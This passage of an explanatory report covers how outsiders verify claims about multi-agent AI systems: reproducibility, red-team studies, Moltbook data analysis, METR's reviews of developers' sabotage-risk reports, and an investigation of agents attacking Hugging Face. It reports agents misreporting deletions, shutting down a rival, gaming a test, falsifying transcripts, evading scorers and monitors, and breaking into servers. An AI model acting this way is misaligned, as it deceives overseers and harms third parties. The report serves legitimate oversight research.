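Bansal and colleagues released their market's code, their synthetic data and their experimental protocols. An outsider can rerun the code with the same models to check whether chance produced the reported numbers, or substitute newer models to find out whether newer agents also favour the first offer. She could also make each customer's agent wait until every offer had arrived. If the preference for the first offer disappeared, a marketplace operator could solve the problem by imposing the same simple rule, whichever models its users chose.

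Researchers can rerun experiments on the commercial models only while the developers keep those versions available. The Concordia contest used an open-weight model, Gemma 2, throughout, so outsiders can keep using the same model even if Google stops supporting it.

Open code also helps outsiders tell whether a model performed poorly because it is weak or because the harness didn't suit it. Qwen3-14b, one of the models in the simulated market, performed poorly in both agent conditions. When Bansal and colleagues read through seven trials, they found agents that stopped before paying, confused their own role with another's or bought far too much. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model but acknowledge that their prompts may not have suited it. An outsider could rewrite the prompts and see how much of the failure remains.

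### Six agents with real tools

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a live experiment from February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a model to tools, lasting memory and messaging services. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. The agents could run programs, manage email accounts and talk to people and other agents on Discord, a group-chat service. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

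The study reports 11 main cases. In one, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the evidence. The agent disabled its owner's email program and reported that the secret was gone, but anyone could still recover the underlying data. Another agent refused a direct request for private information and then disclosed the same information in response to a different request.

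Some failures required more than one agent. In one case, an agent passed another agent instructions that an outsider could edit, so the outsider could influence the second agent too. In another, two agents correctly concluded that a suspicious message was fraudulent, but both relied on an account that, according to the message, an attacker had taken over. Their agreement made them look more reliable than they were, because both had made the same mistake.

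The agents also helped each other. One warned another that a researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, and the second agent stopped complying. The second agent announced that it had learned a lesson but did not save the new rule in its memory, so it might well have complied again later, even though someone reading only the chat would think the problem was solved.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures were possible, for which one example is enough. They did not try to estimate how often the failures occur. They gave the agents unusually broad permissions and let many people talk to them, against OpenClaw's security advice. An owner who follows that advice faces less risk.

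The agents also acted on their own less than the word "autonomous" suggests, since people initiated most of their actions. OpenClaw can wake an agent at regular intervals or run a task on a schedule, but the agents rarely used these functions unless their owners told them to. Scheduled tasks often failed until the researchers upgraded the software on 10 February, partway through the study, so comparing the agents' initiative before and after that date would partly measure the effect of the upgrade.

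Shapira and colleagues published links to raw logs of the chats and the agents' sessions. Outsiders can use the logs to check who prompted each step, but would struggle to repeat the experiment because the results depended on 20 people improvising, often in response to what an agent had just written. Somebody could send the same messages to six new agents, but the messages would stop making sense as soon as an agent gave a different reply.

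### How researchers collected data from Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. Within days they appeared to have founded a religion and published manifestos against humanity, and both stories made headlines. In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) counted six academic papers on OpenClaw and Moltbook within 14 days, none of them peer reviewed. Five were about Moltbook, and the other tested 131 add-ons for OpenClaw. Weidener and colleagues had an interest in finding faults, because they presented two platforms of their own as a remedy.

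The early papers used small samples. According to Weidener and colleagues, one group analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first 72 hours, another 39,026 posts, and another 44,411. Later researchers collected far more, usually with programs that repeatedly requested public posts through the site's API. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) covers 370,737 posts, or 51.7 per cent of those from the first 12 days. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and includes 92.8 per cent of all posts but only 78.8 per cent of comments. The missing comments make conversations harder to study, because a post whose replies are missing from the data looks like one that nobody answered.

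Researchers needed no special permission for this work, but their access depended on the site's owner. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). Public data remained available for some time afterwards. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) combined collections from April, May and June into a set of 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents.

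### Why posts do not show who chose an action

The same post can come about in several ways. The owner may have written it and sent it through the agent's account, told the agent to post about a topic, or given the agent standing instructions weeks earlier. The agent may also have followed a suggestion from the platform. Outsiders can see the post but not the agent's instructions.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that journalists at 404 Media found a security hole that let people post as any agent on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook's instructions also suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Before a security breach forced the site offline, 17.2 per cent of posts referred to "my human". A reader who had not seen the instructions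 could have mistaken the phrase for a custom the agents had invented.

Even an agent that nobody interrupts follows its owner's configuration. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, so an agent may post harmful content because its owner asked for it. Some studies do not account for this. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans take part in the interaction. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They may be right, but the public record would look much the same if owners noticed which topics earned upvotes and told their agents to post more about them.

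Li tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those whose owners intervened. Agents built with OpenClaw can wake every few hours to visit the site, so Li expected the first group to post regularly and the second irregularly. For each of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. It is 0 when the gaps are perfectly even. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of authors below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9 per cent as ambiguous. Li also traced six famous themes, including the religion and the hostility to humans, to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous author.

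The method can misclassify an agent that runs entirely by itself. If an agent visits every four hours and posts on a random share *p* of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half its visits therefore scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three visits in four. The 44 hours when the site was offline cause a bigger problem. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during those 44 hours, would score 1.02 if the long gap counts as an interval, and Li's thresholds would class it as human-influenced. The method could also class an agent as autonomous when its owner wrote every post and scheduled them evenly.

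Li tested the method mainly on the site's restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand because the site had reset every login. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive owners returned first. But the paper also attributes a burst of regular posting in the following days to agents that needed no reconnection and returned before their human operators, which contradicts the first explanation. Eziz, whose paper is one of the six that Weidener and colleagues reviewed, found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts. Li's percentages are therefore better read as a rough sign that people influenced much of Moltbook than as a count of autonomous agents.

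Lai and colleagues also studied the agents' owners. They first measured how varied each agent's posts were in meaning and how much they differed from other agents' posts. Among 30,076 regularly active agents, output became more repetitive over the weeks and slightly more alike between agents, but a minority stayed distinctive. They then interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners of the more varied agents tended to supply wide-ranging material and to change it when the posts became repetitive. A researcher who had only the posts might have credited the variety to the model. The interview sample was small and unusual, since all 11 owners were men and eight worked in technology, and the study cannot show that the owners' habits caused the difference.

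Another solution is for researchers to put their own agents on the site. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) does this with agents that differ in personality, model and operating rules. The researchers instructed some agents to act without waiting for human input and others to keep no memory between sessions. They know their own agents' exact instructions, but not those of the agents that reply.

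### Counting agents that influence each other

Large numbers of agents can make a study look more conclusive than it is, because agents in the same run influence each other. Statisticians measure how alike such agents are with the within-run correlation, ρ. It is 0 if agents from the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if all the agents in a run behave identically. With *m* agents in each run, the design effect is

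1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average over all the agents. The 1 stands for an agent's own variation, and the rest comes from what it shares with each of the *m* − 1 others in its group. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise average.

With 100 agents per run and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Ten such runs contain 1,000 agents but carry about as much information as 1,000 / 10.9 ≈ 92 independent ones. If 30 per cent of the agents misbehave, a researcher who ignores the grouping would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 9.

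Adding agents to each run hardly helps. At this correlation, a run can never be worth more than 1 / 0.1 = 10 independent agents, even if it contains a million. More runs help a great deal, as the same 1,000 agents show when a researcher divides them differently:

| Arrangement | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 agents | 100.9 | 10 |
| 10 runs of 100 agents | 10.9 | 92 |
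| 50 runs of 20 agents | 2.9 | 345 |
| 100 runs of 10 agents | 1.9 | 526 |

The table uses a correlation of 0.1 for every group size, but the correlation may change with size. Small groups may also be a poor substitute for large ones, because ten agents might never do what a thousand would. Researchers who care about large groups have to fund many large runs or accept wide margins of error. They also need several runs to estimate the correlation, because they can't tell from a single run which similarities are specific to that run and which are common to all agents.

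As a simple precaution, researchers can calculate one result per run and treat each run as one observation. Bansal and colleagues did something close to this when they reported the mean and standard deviation of five runs of each experiment. With only five runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean, if the results follow a bell curve.

Data can also be grouped at other levels. The average score in the Concordia contest has a standard error of only 0.005, but all the scores come from 14 scenarios, and in one of them agents reached nearly 90 per cent of the maximum. Fourteen different scenarios could have produced a different average. On Moltbook, posts by the same author form a group. Lai and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between the same agent's rankings in different weeks. Ten weeks of data on one agent therefore have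 a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so for estimating an average they provide less information than one week of data from each of two unrelated agents.

A few prolific accounts can also dominate the totals. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) includes an author with 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments, almost all of them on a single day. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), comments on Moltbook and Reddit differed in their use of function words, such as "the" and "of", by 0.99 standard deviations, but by about 0.74 when the researchers gave every author equal weight. The same adjustment widened the gap in emotional language, so heavy posters had exaggerated one difference and hidden part of the other.

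### What one spectacular run proves

In one sense, all of Moltbook is a single run, because its agents shared a site, a set of suggestions and heavy publicity. Nobody knows what a second Moltbook with different early members would have looked like. Researchers can use its millions of posts to describe this network precisely and still not know how networks of agents usually develop.

A single dramatic result in the laboratory is weak evidence of how often that result occurs. If a researcher makes one run and the agents form a cartel, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true frequency of cartels extends from 2.5 per cent, or one run in 40, to 100 per cent. Even that interval assumes that the researcher decided to report the run before seeing the result. People usually hear about a run because it was spectacular, and a run selected that way provides almost no information about frequency.

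One run is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. If a company states that its agents never destroy their owner's files at a stranger's request, one documented case proves it wrong. The documentation must cover the outcome as well as the transcript, and it must show what people told the agents to do. The email case in *Agents of Chaos* largely meets this standard, since the chat and session logs are public. The founding post of Moltbook's religion does not, because nobody outside can tell whether the idea came from an agent or its owner.

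### What these experiments can show about agents inside a company

Agents inside an AI company may run on unreleased models, with tools and instructions that outsiders have never seen. Outside researchers can still test the company's explanation of the agents' behaviour by running controlled experiments with public models. If the company blames a failure on a shared message board, for example, researchers can run groups of agents with and without one and compare the results. A large difference over many runs would make the explanation more plausible, but it would not prove that the message board caused the original failure, because the company's agents may have failed for another reason.

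A negative result is harder to use. If public models never reproduce the failure, the company's agents may be more capable, or their harness may allow something that the outsider's does not. On the sepsis task, changing the model almost eliminated the gap between teams and single agents. An outsider without access to the internal model therefore can't treat her failure to reproduce a result as a refutation, or promise that a group of agents that behaves well in her simulation will behave well on the company's servers.

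Live studies are more useful for deciding what to ask the company. After reading *Agents of Chaos*, an investigator would want to compare the agents' reports with the actual state of the system, find out who started each action and check whether one agent had passed bad instructions to another. But she cannot learn from the study how often such problems occur in the company. The study's agents served individual owners and dealt with people who were trying to mislead them, while a company's agents may work mostly with its own staff and with each other, under stricter or looser permissions.

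Who chose an action should be easier to establish inside a company than on Moltbook. If the company has kept complete logs, including the instructions, the human messages and the time of every tool call, an outsider could see whether an employee asked for an action or an agent took it unprompted.

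## Outside review of developers' own safety reports

Outsiders who cannot run a company's experiment can still examine how the company ran it. They read its report, ask for unpublished evidence, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, has published several such reviews. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for the work, though companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Most of its reviews concern single models, but the same methods apply to reports on groups of agents.

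### OpenAI's three kinds of external testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, outside teams apply their own methods to a model, often before its release. Outside teams tested GPT-5's ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers and attack computer systems, among other things. OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the chain of thought.

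In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey about it. For GPT-5, a panel tested a version that refuses nothing on their own biological scenarios and rated how much it would help a novice. In the invented price-fixing case, an expert in competition law might bargain with the agents and judge whether their conduct amounted to collusion. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how OpenAI tested a model and interpreted the results, without repeating the test.

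OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methodology for testing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in 2025. Anyone can fine-tune such a model, meaning train it further on selected data. To find out whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking, OpenAI fine-tuned it for these purposes itself. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat this, so outsiders would be more useful checking its work. The argument is reasonable, and it would apply equally to an experiment with thousands of agents running on an expensive model. However, outsiders depend most on the company's account when they are least able to repeat its tests.

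### What the gpt-oss reviewers saw and changed

METR (2025) and the other reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from the tests. They then met the researchers to ask questions. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini. OpenAI later ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' advice into account. METR does not list transcripts from these final runs among the materials it saw.

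OpenAI also set the scope. Each recommendation had to concern additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

Within those limits, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could affect whether OpenAI classed a model as having "High" capability, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran it on all the models, and added protocols with deliberate errors to the training data.

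OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, perhaps because it considered OpenAI to have only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which asked for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability. Outsiders can see that the test improved, but they cannot check that conclusion against the thresholds.

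METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which concerned these same criteria. METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers, which treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In a multi-agent experiment on such a model, the confidential outputs would include every message the agents sent.

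### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report

METR had more time and more material when it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* the same year. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's Claude models would contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or running copies of itself without permission. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

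According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft report on 20 August, along with its proposed redactions and replacement text. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and permission to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator that had tested an early version of the model.

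METR then listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, because that would make the tests misleading. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published its assessment, it had interviewed only one and found no substantial inconsistencies.

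If a developer penalises a model for writing about bad intentions in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide those intentions rather than give them up. Anthropic first said, in answer to a written question, that it had applied a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers who had only read the draft would probably have accepted the original assumption.

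Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4, but METR had no direct way to check them. The review still led to many changes. An earlier version of it listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of the reasoning. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple harmful goal, so monitors reading its chain of thought could miss it. The model might also recognise a test and behave better during it, a problem called evaluation awareness. METR considered serious hidden misbehaviour unlikely partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities,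 and that reason will be weaker for more capable models.

### How METR judges redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to withhold. METR used four criteria:

- scope, meaning the general nature and extent of the redactions;
- justification, meaning whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- balance, meaning whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency;
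- materiality, meaning whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The 2025 redactions covered details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and conducts internal research. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one. Some of the redacted information affected METR's assessment, because it helped show that the newer models were not dramatically more capable than their predecessors. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and the final report describes the kind of evidence Anthropic shared but omits the figures.

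Readers can't apply the materiality test themselves because they can't see the removed text. Applying it for them is perhaps the most useful thing a reviewer with the full draft can do for the public. But the criteria cover only passages that a company removes from a report, and readers have no sign that a fact is missing if it was never in the draft. When METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, it did not assess whether the report should have included information that Anthropic had given METR privately.

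Redactions have since become more important to METR's conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that in a later study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR said some of the findings that most informed its view of the risk had been redacted. Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgement more than readers of the 2025 review did.

### The Opus 4.6 report

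Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes more than two dozen requests for clarification or further information, some of which took several exchanges. METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It published a review of each version, so readers can see what its comments changed. After the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) also promised a further review if the public version of Anthropic's report differed in a way that affected its opinion.

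Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had said. It would have labelled the fifth as also protecting operational security. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages in full would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding, but that Anthropic could publish part of one with little disadvantage.

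Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's doubts and raised others. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, and that staff had looked at those and found nothing worse than in the rest. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, which meant the model had probably done worse than reported. METR therefore worried slightly less about the model's skill at deception, but slightly more that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

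METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it had two major objections to the evidence. First, Anthropic's alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that the model might recognise as such, and Anthropic had not examined how often this happened or how it affected behaviour. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. For these reasons, METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

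Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it. METR did reword its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants companies' control over future reviews to be limited to redacting sensitive information.

### Criticising a case and building one

METR judges separately whether the reasoning supports a claim and whether METR believes the claim. The two judgements differed in its May 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's work, a section on the risk of AI automating research. That review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is largely about the same survey of 16 employees.

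The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR (2026) rated the miscount a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct it.

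Even 16 clear "no" answers would have been weak evidence. If the 16 people were a random sample of a large staff, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of staff who would have answered differently would run from zero to about 21 per cent. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still chose its direction.

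METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

A reviewer can criticise a developer's case using only the developer's material, by finding a step that does not follow. Building an independent case takes more work, because the reviewer has to decide which risks to consider, gather evidence about each, and defend its own conclusion. A reader who sees only that METR agreed with Anthropic might wrongly infer that Anthropic had proved its point. A bad argument for safety also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had decided by late 2025 to attempt an independent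 assessment of near-term risk across the industry.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week in advance but had no right to approve.

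METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

As for means, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

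The models' opportunity to cause harm depended on the companies' safeguards. The models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their reasoning. Monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's systems from the inside was able to disable or evade some of them.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The conclusion covers the period up to 16 March, four months before the attack by OpenAI's agents. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

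The companies had given up their veto over the text but kept other forms of control. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved METR's use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers can use the report to judge the industry as a whole, but not to decide which of the four companies had the best safeguards.

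### What a document review could detect in a multi-agent experiment

Reviewers could use the same methods on the invented market of 50 price-fixing agents. Suppose the developer planned 20 runs, three of which crashed, and reported that the agents fixed prices in none of the 20. The correct result would be none of the 17 completed runs. If the three had crashed because the agents flooded the message channel while negotiating a common price, the true rate could be three in 20, or 15 per cent. A reviewer with the list of runs could find the error in minutes and ask to see the incomplete logs. Missing results were also a problem in Anthropic's survey and its incomplete scan.

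A reviewer could also catch a wrong competitive price, or a sample that counts agents instead of runs, without access to the model.

By reading Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR also found two weaknesses in the company's reasoning about how agents influence each other. Anthropic argued that a model trying to spread bad aims to other sessions would have to use plain-text channels that staff or automated systems monitor. METR replied that a message able to corrupt other agents might corrupt the monitors too. Anthropic also argued that if such information reached hundreds of agents over a few days, some human operator would probably see it. METR accepted this for agents used inside Anthropic but not for those used by the public.

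Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a multi-agent experiment. Several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). To judge the result, a reviewer would need the number of runs, the agents' instructions and the system's record of the shutdown.

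### What it would miss

A document review is poor at detecting what the documents leave out. If a developer makes 200 runs and hands over 20, those 20 may be complete, consistent and correctly analysed. Reviewers can ask the developer to confirm in writing that there were no others, as METR did with its list of assumptions, but they then have to rely on the developer's answer. The developer may not know the answer if a team discarded early runs without telling whoever wrote the report.

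Message channels that the developer doesn't know about are harder to review. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic about any undisclosed features, giving as an example a scratchpad shared between many copies of a model. Such a question works only if the company knows about the scratchpad. If the 50 sellers instead coordinated through the names of temporary files, and the developer logged only their official messages, the developer could truthfully answer that it knew of no shared scratchpad. The logs would show 50 agents raising their prices separately, and a careful reviewer might well conclude that they had not colluded. A review could have covered the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 only if OpenAI had known about it and told the reviewers.

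Companies also sometimes lose track of agents. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report discloses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could ask about it because Anthropic had found and reported it, but they would have had no reason to ask about an instance the company overlooked.

Reviewers can reduce these gaps by asking good questions, as when METR's request for details led Anthropic to discover the pressure on its models' chains of thought. They can also ask for records that the experimenters did not write. For example, 20 runs of the 50-seller market, at 15,000 requests each, take 300,000 requests. If the company's usage records show three million requests from that project, the company has to explain the other 2.7 million. Those records would reveal discarded runs but not hidden messages, which someone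 would have to look for on the machines that ran the agents.

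## On-site investigation of agent incidents

After an unforeseen incident, outsiders have no developer's report to start from, as they would in a document review. They have to work from raw records, often while the company's staff are still trying to make sense of them. OpenAI let three outsiders do this in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their findings and the terms they worked under appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

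### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data called a flag. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual filters against hacking.

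OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store, which did not separate its users' activity. ExploitGym's developers also estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the software store and began to leave messages there.

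On the evening of 8 July, one agent used the store to ask for help with an impossible task, and its request became the first post on the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They therefore spent most of the following days trying to get past this check, which METR understands was not part of OpenAI's version of the test.

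The agents divided the work. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, some tried to learn how the scorer worked, and others tried to falsify their own transcripts. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Other agents looked for those with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. METR believes the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

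The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents sought private records on its servers that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files, and that afternoon another agent gained the ability to run its own code there. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

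By early on 12 July, the agents had reached several private databases and code repositories. Then a large share of them, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators, stopped running. Many stopped at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

In their chains of thought, many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. One continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections rarely changed what an agent did, although the agent that had found the credentials vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

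### Seven questions and three visits

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had received;
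- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how the agents reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether the agents took active steps to conceal their actions;
- whether the agents collaborated, and how;
- whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI requested the last question. The answer was largely yes, because the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating and the paper motivated them to alter their transcripts.

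The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts. Late on the last day, they also received 1.2 million entries from the board. Agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so these amounted to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries the investigators could not classify. They had almost no time to study this material. In their first draft, which they sent to OpenAI on 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

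OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

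The investigators also took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and the sample suggested that this search had missed most of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent.

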